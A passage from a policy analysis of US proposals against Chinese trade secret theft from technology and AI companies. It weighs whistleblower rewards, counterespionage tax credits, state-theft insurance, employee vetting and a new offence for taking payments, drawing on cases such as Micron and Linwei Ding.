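Companies that sell or manufacture in China also fear retaliation. Lyons cites the clothing company H&M, which lost most of its access to the Chinese market after raising concerns about Xinjiang, and the NBA, which lost hundreds of millions of dollars over one tweet. Neither had accused anyone of theft, so these cases show only that China is willing to punish businesses by restricting their access to its market. Micron is a closer example because it sued over theft, but there is no proof that the lawsuit led China to restrict its products.

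Managers of public companies also have to consider their share price. News of a theft can drive it down and lead investors to ask why security failed. The commercial harm may take five years to appear, so a chief executive who says nothing may have left by then.

Accounting rules also help to hide these losses. Under a standard called ASC 450-20, companies must record a loss in their accounts if it is probable and they can estimate it. They must also disclose, in a note, losses that are only reasonably possible, even if they cannot put a figure on them. Lyons blames this standard for the lack of disclosure, but he mistakes the test for recording a loss for the test for disclosing one. The more basic problem is that companies normally treat research as an expense in the year they pay for it. A training method that took $200 million of experiments to find does not appear among the developer's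 assets, so there is nothing to write off when someone copies it.

Lyons also told the Senate that companies have no duty to report such thefts, but public companies must disclose some of them. Since December 2023, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, has required public companies to disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, or important to investors. But each company makes that decision itself, and the rule does not apply to private companies.

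### What Lyons proposed

The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Stealth Stealing* (2026) lists Lyons, Mark Cohen and Helen Toner as the three witnesses at the hearing on 22 April. Lyons's written testimony contains two proposals about reporting theft.

Under the proposal for companies, a victim of state-sponsored theft would report it confidentially to the Justice Department and receive a share of any criminal fines, sanctions penalties and forfeitures (money or property tied to the crime that a court takes from the offender). A confidential window of 12 to 18 months would protect the company from premature disclosure while the FBI and the intelligence agencies investigated.

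The proposal for individuals would offer money or immigration benefits to members of talent programmes, employees of front companies and other people who know about a theft. Lyons did not suggest a percentage for either companies or individuals.

### The two programmes he wants to copy

The company proposal borrows from the False Claims Act, an 1863 law against defrauding the federal government. Suppose a hospital bills the government for operations it never performed, and a nurse finds out. She can sue the hospital on the government's behalf and keep a share of the money recovered, an arrangement called qui tam. Her complaint stays sealed for at least 60 days while the Justice Department decides whether to take over. If it does, she usually receives 15–25% of the recovery. If it declines, she can continue alone and receive 25–30%. The hospital may owe three times the government's loss, plus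 a penalty for each false bill.

In the year to September 2025, whistleblowers filed 1,297 qui tam suits, and the government recovered more than $6.8 billion under the Act, a record.

The proposal for individuals follows the SEC's whistleblower programme, which Congress created in 2010. Whistleblowers send the SEC information rather than suing, and if it leads to penalties of more than $1 million, they receive 10–30% of what the government collects. By September 2024 the SEC had awarded more than $2.2 billion to 444 people. *The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act*, a brief from the AI policy think tank IAPS, credits the programme with helping to generate over $6 billion in penalties in a decade.

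Both programmes succeed largely because they deal with defendants that have property in the United States and want to stay in business there, such as a hospital group that depends on government insurance or a bank that trades in New York. A Chinese chipmaker with no American customers is under much less pressure to pay.

The company proposal is also not a true qui tam scheme, although Lyons calls it one. Medill explained it as a way for the government to take over lawsuits that companies or individuals have started. In Lyons's text, the company files a report and never sues, so it would have no case to continue on the government's behalf if the Justice Department declined to prosecute. The company would also be reporting a crime against itself, rather than a fraud against the government as a qui tam plaintiff does, and would collect part of the offender's fine.

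Lyons justifies this by saying that the victim receives nothing from a prosecution, but Sinovel's sentence included $57.5 million in restitution for American Superconductor. Lyons also says the fines go to the Treasury. Most go into a Treasury fund that pays for services to crime victims, such as counselling and shelters, so giving companies a share would leave less for those services.

### What a share would be worth

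If Micron had received the 15–25% share that qui tam plaintiffs usually get, it would have collected $9 million to $15 million of UMC's $60 million fine. That is less than 0.2% of the $8.75 billion that Lyons says Micron lost. The real loss was probably much smaller, but even if it was a tenth of that figure, Micron's share would have covered less than 2% of the loss.

Payments in other cases would have been smaller. The largest of these cases was against Hytera, which a federal judge fined $50 million in March 2026 for conspiring to steal Motorola's technology. The chairman's statement to the Senate Judiciary Committee mentions the fine but does not name Hytera.

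| Offender | Criminal fine | Victim's share at 15–25% | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| UMC | $60 million | $9 million to $15 million | Claimed loss of up to $8.75 billion |
| Hytera | $50 million | $7.5 million to $12.5 million | $407.4 million upheld in Motorola's own lawsuit |
| Sinovel | $1.5 million | $225,000 to $375,000 | Loss of more than $550 million, according to the judge |
| Linwei Ding | $2,500 | $375 to $625 | Nearly $190,000 in restitution |
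| Pangang | None | None | The prosecution collapsed |

Forfeitures could add some money. A judge ordered Walter Liew, who sold DuPont's process to Pangang, to forfeit $27.8 million. DuPont's share would have been about $4 million to $7 million if the government had collected the whole amount.

If the offender has no assets the government can seize, the percentage makes no difference. Suppose a jury convicts a Chinese AI company of stealing model weights worth $1 billion. The fine could be up to $3 billion, and a quarter of that is $750 million. But if the company has no property in the United States and refuses to pay, the victim receives nothing. Sanctions don't solve this, because the government does not own the property it freezes and so cannot share it. Fines for violating sanctions come from whoever dealt illegally with the company, and that party may have had no part in the theft.

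The reward also has to outweigh the risk of reporting. Suppose a company makes $500 million a year in profit in China and thinks there is a 5% chance that reporting a theft will cost it a year of that profit. Its expected loss from reporting is $25 million. If it also thinks there is a one-in-four chance that prosecutors will collect a $60 million fine, a reward of 25% of the fine has an expected value of only $3.75 million, so the company will probably stay silent.

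The scheme would reward some companies for reports they would have made anyway. Google, whose main services China blocks, reported Ding to the FBI about a week after learning of his talk in Beijing, even though there was no reward for doing so.

Confidentiality may matter more to a company than the money, because it directly reduces the risk of retaliation. But 12 to 18 months of confidentiality is short for these cases. Sinovel was convicted more than six years after American Superconductor discovered the theft. An indictment may call the victim "Company A", but competitors in a small industry can often guess the name.

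Staying silent for 18 months would also use up half of the three years that a victim has to sue under the Defend Trade Secrets Act. Congress could pause that deadline during the investigation, but it would be harder to help a company that needs an urgent injunction, since judges are sceptical of urgency after a long wait. An AI developer's stolen weights could easily lose their value before the 18 months end.

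### What insiders know

Someone who works for the recipient of stolen files may know who asked for them, where they are and whether engineers used them. Victims and prosecutors find this evidence the hardest to get. It might have helped in the failed prosecution of Fujian Jinhua, and it would be even more useful against a developer that kept a stolen model on its own servers.

Google learned of Ding's talk in Beijing from an outsider. Under a copy of the SEC's programme, that person would have earned nothing, even for telling the government directly, because Ding's fine was far below the SEC's $1 million threshold. Such a threshold can rule out rewards for reporting an important theft if the thief has little money.

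A fixed reward would avoid this problem. The State Department's Rewards for Justice programme already offers up to $10 million for information about people who carry out cyberattacks on American critical infrastructure for a foreign government. It can pay whether or not anyone collects a fine. Congress could offer a similar reward for evidence that a foreign company holds stolen model weights, although taxpayers would have to fund it.

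For some Chinese engineers, permission to live in the United States may be worth more than cash. The government can already give S visas to as many as 200 criminal informants a year, but a law enforcement agency has to sponsor each one. Lyons wants a clearer route for people under pressure to spy, with protection instead of prosecution. Some would still refuse because of the forms of coercion he describes in his testimony, family pressure and bans on leaving China, since a US visa for an engineer does little for parents who are still there.

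### Existing protections and the bills in Congress

To prove a theft, an insider may have to hand over stolen files that contain trade secrets. Since 2016, section 1833(b) of the federal criminal code has given people immunity under trade secret law when they disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law.

This immunity does not excuse someone who broke into a computer to get the files or took part in the original theft. It also does not bar an employer from firing the whistleblower. An employee may have to go through part of a lawsuit before finding out whether the immunity applies. In 2016 a federal judge in Massachusetts refused to dismiss a claim by the insurer Unum against an employee who had given its documents to his lawyer, because the judge did not yet have enough facts to decide.

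Since August 2024, the Justice Department has offered to pay for some tips about corporate crime under a three-year pilot. An individual can receive up to 30% of the first $100 million the government collects in forfeiture and up to 5% of the next $400 million, as long as the total forfeited exceeds $1 million. In May 2025 the department added sanctions violations and customs fraud to the eligible subjects, but not trade secret theft. An engineer who had reported Ding's theft would therefore not qualify, although a banker who reported illegal payments to MiraclePlus might.

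The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act would create a permanent award programme for reporting export-control violations. Despite its name, it mainly concerns smugglers, who usually buy the chips and then ship them to China without a licence. Whistleblowers would receive 10–30% of the fines the government collects, according to the Office of Senator Mark Warner's *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (2026). The Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls, would have to open an investigation within 60 days of a credible report and update the whistleblower every 30 days. PolicyRisk's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* adds that non-US citizens could qualify for an award, and that the fine would have to exceed $1 million.

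The bill could cover some thefts of trade secrets too. Export controls apply to technical information as well as goods, so an engineer who sends a restricted chip design to Shanghai without a licence may violate them. Someone who reported such a theft could receive an award if the tip led to a large enough fine.

Awards make more sense for export violations than for most trade secret thefts, because the offender is often an American company. In July 2025 Cadence, a Californian maker of chip-design software, agreed to pay more than $140 million over illegal sales to a Chinese military university. If the full amount had counted towards an award, a whistleblower could have received $14 million to $42 million.

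A House committee approved its own version of the bill on 22 April 2026, the day of the Judiciary Committee's hearing, and the Senate passed the bill on 20 May. The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) lists three other export-control bills that the House included in its final version of the annual defence bill in December, but not this one.

Senator Chuck Grassley's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* offers no awards, but it may help more people inside AI companies. The U.S. Senate bill would prohibit employers from punishing staff who report "AI security vulnerabilities", which include security lapses that could let someone, including a foreign entity, steal advanced AI technology. An engineer could therefore warn the government that a laboratory's model weights were poorly guarded before anyone stole them.

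Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, sent the company's board a memo in 2023 about its defences against foreign theft. He said that OpenAI reprimanded him for the memo and cited it when it fired him in 2024. OpenAI said that the concerns he raised had not led to his departure.

Grassley introduced the bill in May 2025. Under it, a worker who suffered retaliation could get the job back with double the lost pay, according to Legisletter's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a summary last updated in June 2026. The summary lists no action since the bill was referred to a Senate committee. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections in June as an amendment to the defence bill. The amendment would also protect contractors. A separate draft,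 the Great American AI Act, contains whistleblower protections too.

California already has an AI whistleblower law, SB 53, but Sayidali and colleagues point out that it protects safety warnings only if they concern catastrophic risks, such as more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage. An employee worried about a stolen training method might struggle to show that the theft poses such a risk.

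### Paid witnesses and false accusations

Defence lawyers would tell jurors that a whistleblower had a financial interest in a conviction. American courts allow testimony from paid informants, but prosecutors must disclose the arrangement, and judges often tell jurors to treat the testimony with caution. Payment weakens the case less if the informant leads investigators to documents or computer records that can prove it without the informant's word.

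Paying companies raises a harder problem because it gives them a reason to overstate what the stolen secret is worth. The victim's employees often have to explain that value to the court, and the maximum fine for an organisation can be three times as high. If the victim received 25% of the fine, every extra million dollars in the valuation could bring it up to $750,000. A judge could reduce this temptation by relying on an independent valuation, but defence lawyers would still have good grounds to question the company's evidence.

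Rewards could also encourage false accusations. A company might report a former employee to discourage others from leaving, or report a competitor to damage its business. A colleague hoping for an award could mistake an innocent engineer's job change or return to China for evidence of theft. The accused could not respond during the confidential window because they would not know about the accusation.

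Investigators can misunderstand technical evidence even when no one is offered a reward for reporting theft. In May 2015, prosecutors charged Xiaoxing Xi, a physicist at Temple University in Philadelphia, with sharing the design of an American device called a pocket heater with colleagues in China, and FBI agents arrested him at gunpoint in front of his family. Prosecutors dropped the case that September, after experts explained that his messages concerned different technology.

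Existing programmes have some safeguards against false accusations. Lying to federal agents is a crime, and the SEC can bar people who repeatedly file frivolous claims. Paying only after a successful case also means that a failed accusation earns nothing, but it doesn't compensate the person wrongly accused. Congress could require evidence beyond a person's nationality, travel or change of employer before investigators act on a paid tip.

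### The constitutional challenge to qui tam

In September 2024, a federal judge in Florida, Kathryn Kimball Mizelle, held in *Zafirov* that the qui tam part of the False Claims Act, which lets private people sue for the government, is unconstitutional. She reasoned that these people exercise the power of federal officers, whom the Constitution requires the government to appoint. The Eleventh Circuit heard an appeal in December 2025. Other federal appeals courts had upheld qui tam suits. The Supreme Court ruled in 2000 that private plaintiffs have a sufficient interest to bring them, but it did not decide the appointments question.

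Lyons's proposal should survive even if qui tam does not, because companies would only supply information and the Justice Department would decide whether to prosecute. Medill's description implies that companies could sue on the government's behalf. If Congress rewrote the proposal to allow that, it would face the same objection as qui tam.

### Whether investigators could handle more tips

According to Lyons, the Justice Department brings only 10 to 20 economic espionage and trade secret cases a year, compared with thousands of incidents. He gives no source for the number of incidents. Citing the FBI, Medill reports that about 60% of trade secret cases involve China and that 80% of economic espionage prosecutions concern conduct that would benefit Beijing.

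More tips would increase the number of cases only if a shortage of tips is limiting it. In 2022 Christopher Wray, then the FBI's director, said the bureau had more than 2,000 investigations into attempts by the Chinese government to steal information or technology. Even if only a tenth of them concerned trade secrets, they would outnumber a year's prosecutions by at least ten to one. Investigations can last for years and many should end without charges, but the gap suggests that prosecutors lack usable evidence and suspects they can arrest. Tips from inside the company that received the secrets could help with the evidence, but another report from a victim that has lost a file often would not.

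A popular reward programme also attracts many useless tips. The SEC received almost 25,000 tips in the year to September 2024, more than half of them from two people, and made awards to 47 individuals. If a trade secret programme brought in 500 reports a year and each took an agent two weeks to assess, the FBI would need about 20 full-time agents for these assessments alone.

Those agents would have to come from other work. Figures Warner released in October 2025 indicated that nearly a quarter of FBI agents were working on immigration enforcement. The chip-smuggling bill would create a similar problem at the Bureau of Industry and Security, because it sets a 60-day deadline but appropriates no new money. The bill's fund would depend on fines, which come in long after the first tips. IAPS, which supports the bill, already considers the bureau's enforcement seriously inadequate.

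## Tax credits and insurance for corporate counterespionage

Rewards for reporting theft don't help when nobody has noticed it. Google's software missed Linwei Ding's uploads for 19 months, and hackers had access to Nortel's network for years. To improve detection, Tom Lyons and Benjamin Jensen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies have asked Congress for a tax credit worth a share of what a company spends on protection. Lyons also proposes government-backed insurance and wider powers to vet employees. A credit could help small firms, but it is a poor way to protect the few AI developers whose model weights a foreign state most wants.

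### Why companies spend too little

Lyons told the Senate Judiciary Committee that counterespionage programmes are "pure cost centers". A security chief who wants money for monitoring has to compete with managers whose projects will bring in sales. The Department of Homeland Security's 2013 *Cybersecurity Incentives Study* acknowledged that companies may have good reason to doubt the return on security spending when they can't measure the benefits immediately.

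Companies also ignore losses that fall on other people. Suppose a $5 million monitoring programme would reduce the chance of a particular theft by ten percentage points, and the theft would cost the company $45 million and the rest of the country $55 million. The programme would be worth $10 million to the country but only $4.5 million to the company, so the company wouldn't buy it. A 20% tax credit would reduce the company's cost to $4 million, which would make the programme worth buying.

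The same reasoning lies behind the tax credit for research. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Research and Development (R&D) Tax Credit* (2026), most estimates put the return on research to society at two to four times the return to the company. Neither Lyons nor Jensen offers a comparable figure for counterespionage. Large AI developers already have strong reasons to protect their weights and training methods, since these are much of what they own. But if a foreign army used a stolen model, most of the harm would fall on others, not on the developer.

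### What would qualify

In one sentence of his 2025 testimony to a House subcommittee, Jensen suggested tax credits and other incentives for AI firms to strengthen their cyber defences, detect unusual activity and verify their users. Verifying users would help against the false accounts used in distillation campaigns. Lyons's proposal would cover insider monitoring, inventories of trade secrets, detection of unusual network traffic and policies on foreign travel.

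Neither proposes a rate, a cap or a way to audit claims, and neither says whether a company that owes no tax would get cash. Lyons asks only for "a meaningful share" of the spending.

Deciding which expenses qualify for a counterespionage credit would be difficult, because a secure login system keeps out ordinary criminals as well as spies. The research credit has a similar problem. GAO's *Tax Policy* (2009), a report by Congress's auditors, found that companies and the tax authorities often disagreed over which expenses were research and how to document them. This uncertainty weakened the incentive, because companies could not be sure of receiving the credit. Auditors of a counterespionage credit might also ask to see a company's inventory of trade secrets, which would be valuable to a spy. Congress could avoid this by having an approved assessor inspect the company and send the tax authorities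 only a certificate.

A credit for spending would also pay for protection that doesn't work. Google could have claimed it for the software that missed Ding's uploads.

### The nearest bills

Neither proposal appears to have become a bill. The closest federal text is U.S. Representative Scott Fitzgerald's draft *Small Business Cybersecurity Act of 2024*. It would have given defence contractors with no more than 50 employees a tax credit for 30% of what they spent proving that they met the Pentagon's cybersecurity rules and fixing any gaps. Each firm could have claimed up to $50,000 over its lifetime, the credit on about $167,000 of spending. The draft did not become law. In 2025 Fitzgerald proposed an amendment, published by the House Rules Committee, that would have required only a report on the tax credits and other federal help already available for these compliance assessments.

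Maryland has had a tax credit for cybersecurity since 2018. It covers half the price of products and services that firms with fewer than 50 employees in the state buy from Maryland sellers, according to the Maryland Department of Commerce's *Buy Maryland Cybersecurity Tax Credit (BMC)*. Few firms have used it. The state could have awarded $4 million every year, but a Maryland General Assembly document puts the total over the credit's lifetime at just over $3 million. A 2026 bill would have made the credit fully refundable, so that a firm whose credit exceeded its tax bill would receive the excess in cash, according to the Maryland Department of Legislative Services' *Income Tax* (2026). The bill passed one chamber and died in a committee of the other, according to LegiScan's *MD SB25* (2026). This suggests that even a 50% discount won't persuade many small firms to buy protection, though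 the requirement to use local sellers may have put some off.

### A $10 million example

Suppose a profitable company spends $10 million on qualifying protection and receives a 20% credit, or $2 million. Without the credit, it could deduct the whole $10 million and save $2.1 million at the 21% corporate tax rate. Under Fitzgerald's draft, as under the research credit, companies cannot also deduct the part of the cost that the credit covers, so the company would deduct only $8 million and save $1.68 million. Together, the credit and the smaller deduction would save it $3.68 million, which is $1.58 million more than it would save without the credit.

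To use the full credit at once, the company would also need to owe roughly $2.7 million in income tax, because most business credits can offset only about 75% of that tax. Owing that much would require about $13 million of taxable income.

A loss-making start-up would get nothing in the first year. It could carry the credit forward for up to 20 years under the usual rules, but if it first made a profit after five years, the $2 million credit would be worth only about $1.2 million today at a 10% discount rate. If it failed before making a profit, it would get nothing.

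| Company spending $10 million | Benefit in the first year | Credit left for later |
|---|---|---|
| Profitable | $1.58 million | None |
| Start-up with an ordinary credit | None | $2 million |
| Start-up that can use the credit against payroll tax | $500,000 | $1.5 million |
| Start-up with a refundable credit | $2 million | None |

The third row follows a rule in the research credit that lets young firms offset up to $500,000 a year of payroll tax. Firms qualify only if they have receipts of $5 million or less and had none more than five years ago. A well-funded AI laboratory with no product yet might qualify, but one with $50 million in sales and heavy losses would not, so it would need a refundable credit.

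### Paying for what companies would have bought anyway

The credit costs the government $2 million whether or not the spending is new. If the company would have spent $9 million without the credit, the government has paid $2 million for $1 million of new protection.

| New spending out of $10 million | Tax forgone per dollar of new protection |
|---|---|
| $10 million | $0.20 |
| $5 million | $0.40 |
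| $2 million | $1.00 |
| $1 million | $2.00 |

GAO estimated that in its first years, from 1981 to 1985, the research credit cost $7 billion in tax revenue and produced $1 billion to $2.5 billion of extra research. The government therefore gave up $2.80 to $7 for each extra dollar of research. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Research Tax Credit* cites studies that found a cost of about one dollar for each extra dollar of research from the 1980s to the early 1990s.

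Companies do about 1% more research for each 1% fall in its cost according to earlier studies, and 2–4% more according to recent ones. If security spending responded similarly, a 20% credit would cost the government about $1.20 per new dollar of security spending on the earlier estimates and 45 cents on the highest recent one. Security spending may respond less because monitoring, unlike research, can't lead to a new product. Some of the money would probably also go into higher pay for security specialists, who are in short supply.

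Congress could try to limit the credit to increases in spending. It tried this with the research credit, and the Congressional Research Service concludes that the result is no better targeted than a flat credit. In one version, a company earns 14% on research spending above half its average for the previous three years. But spending more this year raises that average and reduces later credits, so the real incentive is only about 8%. A counterespionage credit built this way would also give less to companies that were already spending on protection before the credit began.

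A credit that loses $2 in tax revenue for each dollar of new spending on protection could still be worthwhile if that spending prevented a very costly theft. But the money would have to reach companies that lack protection. In 2005, 549 corporations with receipts of at least $1 billion claimed more than half of the research credit, and companies of that size usually have security departments already. A low cap like Fitzgerald's would direct more of the money to small firms.

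### What it takes to keep out a state

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the research organisation RAND, defines five security levels by the attackers each should stop. The budgets in the table are what RAND assumed an attacker might spend on a single operation.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Attacker's budget |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur | Up to $1,000 |
| 2 | A professional looking for easy targets | Up to $10,000 |
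| 3 | A criminal syndicate or an insider | Up to $1 million |
| 4 | A leading state agency on a routine operation | Up to $10 million |
| 5 | One of the most capable states on a top-priority operation | Up to $1 billion |

Some of RAND's recommendations are fairly cheap, such as keeping fewer copies of the weights and giving fewer employees access to them. But RAND judged that the fifth security level was not yet possible and would probably require help from national security agencies. The SL5 Task Force, a group of specialists formed later to make that level achievable, has worked on secure buildings, isolated networks, trustworthy hardware, staff vetting and supplier checks. A developer would have to plan much of this before building a data centre.

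The leading developers have set lower security targets. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it adopted a standard designed to stop criminals and most corporate spies, but not sophisticated insiders or states that specifically target the company. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework recommended the fourth level for models that could fully automate AI research and lower levels for other dangerous abilities. When Anthropic revised its safety policy in 2026, it cited RAND's view that the fifth level was out of reach. The companies chose these targets themselves, and outsiders can't easily check whether the companies meet them.

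A tax credit could help a developer move from the second level to the third, because the developer can buy most of what that step requires. Its 20% discount would help much less at the top of the scale, where developers need things they can't buy, such as secret intelligence about the people planning to attack them and hardware that nobody sells yet.

Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026) reports that Frank Cilluffo, a former homeland security official, told a House hearing in July 2026 that China's Ministry of State Security would now be looking at the companies that build the most advanced models. The White House had told national security agencies to help protect American AI, but it had not created a dedicated counterintelligence framework like the one for quantum research.

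### Binding rules

A tax credit lets each company decide how much protection to buy. This is a serious weakness when several developers have similar models, because a thief needs to steal from only the least careful one. A binding rule could require every developer above a certain size to reach the third security level by one date and the fourth by another, and inspectors could test the defences. Developers that spend billions of dollars on computing can pay for this without a subsidy.

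INSA's *Countering Insider Theft of National Security Technology* (2025), from an association of intelligence and security professionals, proposes written security requirements and inspections for companies that do no classified work, similar to the rules for contractors that do. But it also cites a finding that the number of small businesses in the defence industry fell by 40% in ten years, under pressure from regulation and economic conditions. It therefore recommends federal money to help small firms and universities comply. Fitzgerald's draft likewise subsidised an assessment that the Pentagon already required.

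This combination is better than a general credit because the rule determines what a firm must do and the subsidy goes to firms that would struggle to afford it. The rule can still fail if inspectors only check whether a company has monitoring software, since Google would have passed that check while Ding was copying its files. A useful inspection would include attempts to take files out using methods from real thefts. A rule also cannot require the fifth level yet, because no one has worked out how to reach it.

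### Insuring against theft by a state

Lyons bases his insurance proposal on the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002. The act requires commercial property and casualty insurers to offer terrorism cover, and the Treasury pays part of their losses after an attack, according to InsureReinsure's *Congress Moves to Extend the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act Until 2034* (2026). The programme expires at the end of 2027. The House voted 373–15 in June 2026 to renew it for seven years but had not yet settled its differences with the Senate, according to *Reauthorizing Federal Terrorism Insurance*, a page from RER, a property industry group.

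Under Lyons's version, a company would need an adequate counterespionage programme to qualify for insurance, and a better programme would earn it a discount on each year's premium. The company would also have to report a theft to claim for it.

Terrorism insurance is an imperfect model for insuring trade secrets. Insurers had covered terrorism before the attacks of September 2001 and then began to exclude it, so Congress was restoring cover that they already knew how to sell. They have much less experience of covering stolen trade secrets. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (2026) makes a similar point about cyber insurance: it considers the terrorism programme a useful model but notes that the programme was meant to reverse an exclusion.

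Insurers would struggle to set a premium because most victims keep quiet, which makes the chance of a theft hard to estimate. For $100 million of cover, the fair annual premium before the insurer's costs is $500,000 if the chance of a theft each year is 0.5%, but $5 million if it is 5%. Insurers can't tell which is closer. They would also have to value the loss, and an estimate for a stolen secret can be as doubtful as the $8.75 billion in Micron's case, whereas a burnt factory has a rebuilding cost. A policy could avoid disputes over the secret's value by paying a fixed sum agreed in advance, or by covering only the cost of investigating and suing.

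Insurance can also make a company less careful, which economists call moral hazard. Insurers usually limit this by making the company bear part of each loss and by inspecting its defences. Lyons's requirement for an adequate programme would help only if someone checked the programme before a theft. An insurer that first examined it after a claim would have a financial reason to find it inadequate.

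The worst difficulty with the insurance Lyons proposes is proving that a state was responsible, because the policy would cover only theft by foreign state actors. Prosecutors could not prove a link to the Chinese state in Ding's case, so Google might have paid premiums for years and received nothing. Ritti (2026), in *Congress takes aim at familiar foil in US economic espionage prosecutions*, finds the same difficulty across nearly three decades of cases.

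An insurance programme need not use the criminal standard of proof. The Treasury secretary decides whether an attack counts as terrorism under the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002 (TRIA), and an official could similarly decide whether a theft was state-sponsored. But each payment would then amount to an official accusation against China or another state, and diplomats might press for delay. The Treasury did not certify even the 2013 Boston Marathon bombing as an act of terrorism. Hermann's *The TRIA Challenge Revisited* questions whether the certification process can cope with cyberattacks.

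Congress could instead define state responsibility broadly. A July 2026 U.S. House bill, the *Stop PRC Economic Espionage Act of 2026*, would treat any entity based in a foreign adversary country as a foreign instrumentality. If the insurance used that definition, Ding's Shanghai company would count. The broad definition would be easier to administer, but it would weaken the case for public money because taxpayers would be insuring American companies against ordinary theft by private Chinese competitors.

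### Vetting employees

Lyons wants every federal contractor and grant recipient to undergo a counterintelligence assessment and foreign influence background checks. He would also give companies, particularly in technology, federal authority to check their employees for foreign ownership, control or influence. Investigators normally apply that phrase to companies. For a person, it could mean a second salary from a Chinese institute, a place in a talent programme or just family in China.

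He argues that California's Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act impedes counterintelligence checks on job applicants, and asks Congress to override it. As he describes it, the act permits background checks but requires employers to disclose them in writing, obtain consent and let the applicant have a copy of the report. He objects that a counterintelligence assessment "is not something that should be shared" with the applicant.

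This argument has some merit, since a report might reveal what investigators look for or who gave them information. But the California act already has an exception for investigations of suspected wrongdoing by an employee. Overriding the act would also leave the federal Fair Credit Reporting Act in place. When an employer hires an outside firm to run a background check, that law generally requires the employer to notify the person, get their consent, and give them a copy of the report before rejecting them because of it. To allow secret vetting of job applicants, Congress would have to override the California act and amend the federal one.

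Vetting at hiring would have missed the best-known thieves. Ding had been at Google for more than a year before his first known contact with the recruiter in China, and Dejan Karabasevic already worked for American Superconductor when Sinovel approached him. Only repeated checks, which intrude much further into employees' lives, could have picked up these changes.

Most of the employees a check flagged would be innocent. Suppose five of a company's 10,000 employees are stealing secrets, and a check catches 80% of thieves while wrongly flagging 2% of everyone else. It will flag four thieves and about 200 innocent people. If investigators treat relatives in China or a Chinese degree as warning signs, nearly all of those 200 will be of Chinese origin. An engineer who can't see the report can't explain that a payment was a prize or that the investigator confused her with someone else. Failed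 prosecutions of Chinese-born scientists have already shown how easily such mistakes happen.

Federal law prohibits most employers from discriminating by national origin, with an exception for some jobs that require a security clearance. If Congress authorised the check without also widening this exception, a company that rejected applicants because of their families in China could still face lawsuits.

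The policy could also drive away people American AI companies need. Helen Toner told a 2025 House hearing that more than two-thirds of top AI start-ups had an immigrant founder, according to LexBlog. Lyons himself calls the ability to attract Chinese talent a decisive advantage and says the response should target the party-state, not Chinese people. A secret check based partly on family ties would be hard to reconcile with that aim.

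A narrower check would do less harm. A developer could vet only the people with access to its model weights, ask all of them the same questions about outside jobs and foreign payments, and let them respond to any finding. If 200 people had that access, the same 2% error rate would flag about four innocent employees. The developer could spend the rest of its security budget on monitoring file transfers, which doesn't require guessing anyone's loyalties.

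## Punishing recruitment, payment and use, not only the taking

Lyons also wants Congress to criminalize some of the outside payments that employers look for when they vet staff. He told the Senate that recruiters, front companies and state-backed investors can operate legally in the United States because "we only criminalize the final act", the taking of a secret. His proposed offence might deter people from working for known recruitment programmes, but it probably would not have applied to Linwei Ding, and as drafted it would cover harmless academic work.

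### The proposed offence

Lyons proposes that the executive branch designate Foreign Economic Espionage Organisations on the recommendation of the director of national intelligence. The candidates are named talent programmes, businesses that also collect intelligence, "military-civil fusion entities" (bodies that put civilian technology to military use) and some expert networks (firms that pay specialists to answer clients' questions). It would be a crime for anyone to knowingly receive pay, funding or another material benefit from a designated organisation.

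Prosecutors would have to prove only that the government had designated the organisation and that the defendant knowingly accepted the benefit, not that a trade secret was involved.

Lyons models his proposed offence on section 2339B of the federal criminal code, which sets a prison term of up to 20 years for knowingly giving material support to a designated foreign terrorist organisation. The new offence would punish taking money rather than giving support. That would make it much broader in practice, because few people have an innocent reason to work with a terrorist group, while a Chinese university pays thousands of people to teach.

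The terrorism statute also requires that the defendant knew of the designation or of the group's terrorism. Lyons does not say whether "knowingly" would cover the designation or only the payment. This matters because, by his own account, recruits often don't know that the organisation sponsoring them works for the Chinese government. He also does not suggest a maximum sentence or a way to appeal against a designation. Under the terrorism statute, a designated organisation can challenge its designation in court, but a defendant cannot dispute it at trial.

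Under the proposed "off-ramp", a researcher whom Chinese officials were pressuring under the 2017 intelligence law could report the coercion, cooperate and receive protection instead of prosecution. But if she had already taken money, coming forward would mean confessing to the new crime. Her lawyer would probably advise her to stay silent unless Congress wrote the immunity into the statute and specified how soon she had to report.

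### What American law already reaches

Lyons overstates the gap in the law. The Economic Espionage Act covers attempts and conspiracies, so prosecutors do not have to wait until a secret is stolen. In 2017 Yanjun Xu, an officer of China's Ministry of State Security, arranged for a GE Aviation engineer to give a talk at a university in Nanjing and paid him $3,500. The engineer later cooperated with the FBI, and Belgian police arrested Xu when he travelled to meet the engineer. A jury convicted Xu of attempted economic espionage in 2021, although he never got the fan-blade technology he wanted.

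Another federal law makes it a crime to act in the United States as a foreign government's agent without notifying the attorney general. In 2022 a Chicago jury convicted Ji Chaoqun, a former student, under that law. He had supplied Xu's ministry with background reports on engineers it might recruit.

The government can also use sanctions to ban payments. Once Treasury freezes an organisation's property, anyone in the United States who wilfully does business with it can face up to 20 years in prison. An engineer in California who knowingly broke the law by taking money from MiraclePlus would already risk that penalty. Lyons's proposal would mainly add a lower standard than wilfulness and a ground for designation that doesn't depend on a past theft.

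### What would have reached Ding

Ding dealt with four possible sources of money, and the offence would have applied only if the government had designated one of them before that source paid him. Congress cannot criminalise a payment retroactively.

| Source of money | What Ding obtained | When designation would have been needed | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rongshu | A job at about $14,800 a month, which he accepted in June 2022 | Before he drew his pay | It was a private data-security start-up with no known intelligence role |
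| MiraclePlus | Investment in return for 7% of his company | Before it invested | It funded many start-ups, and the government took no action against it until October 2026 |
| Lingang Group | Talks about 10 million yuan in November 2023 | No date would have helped | There is no public evidence that it paid him |
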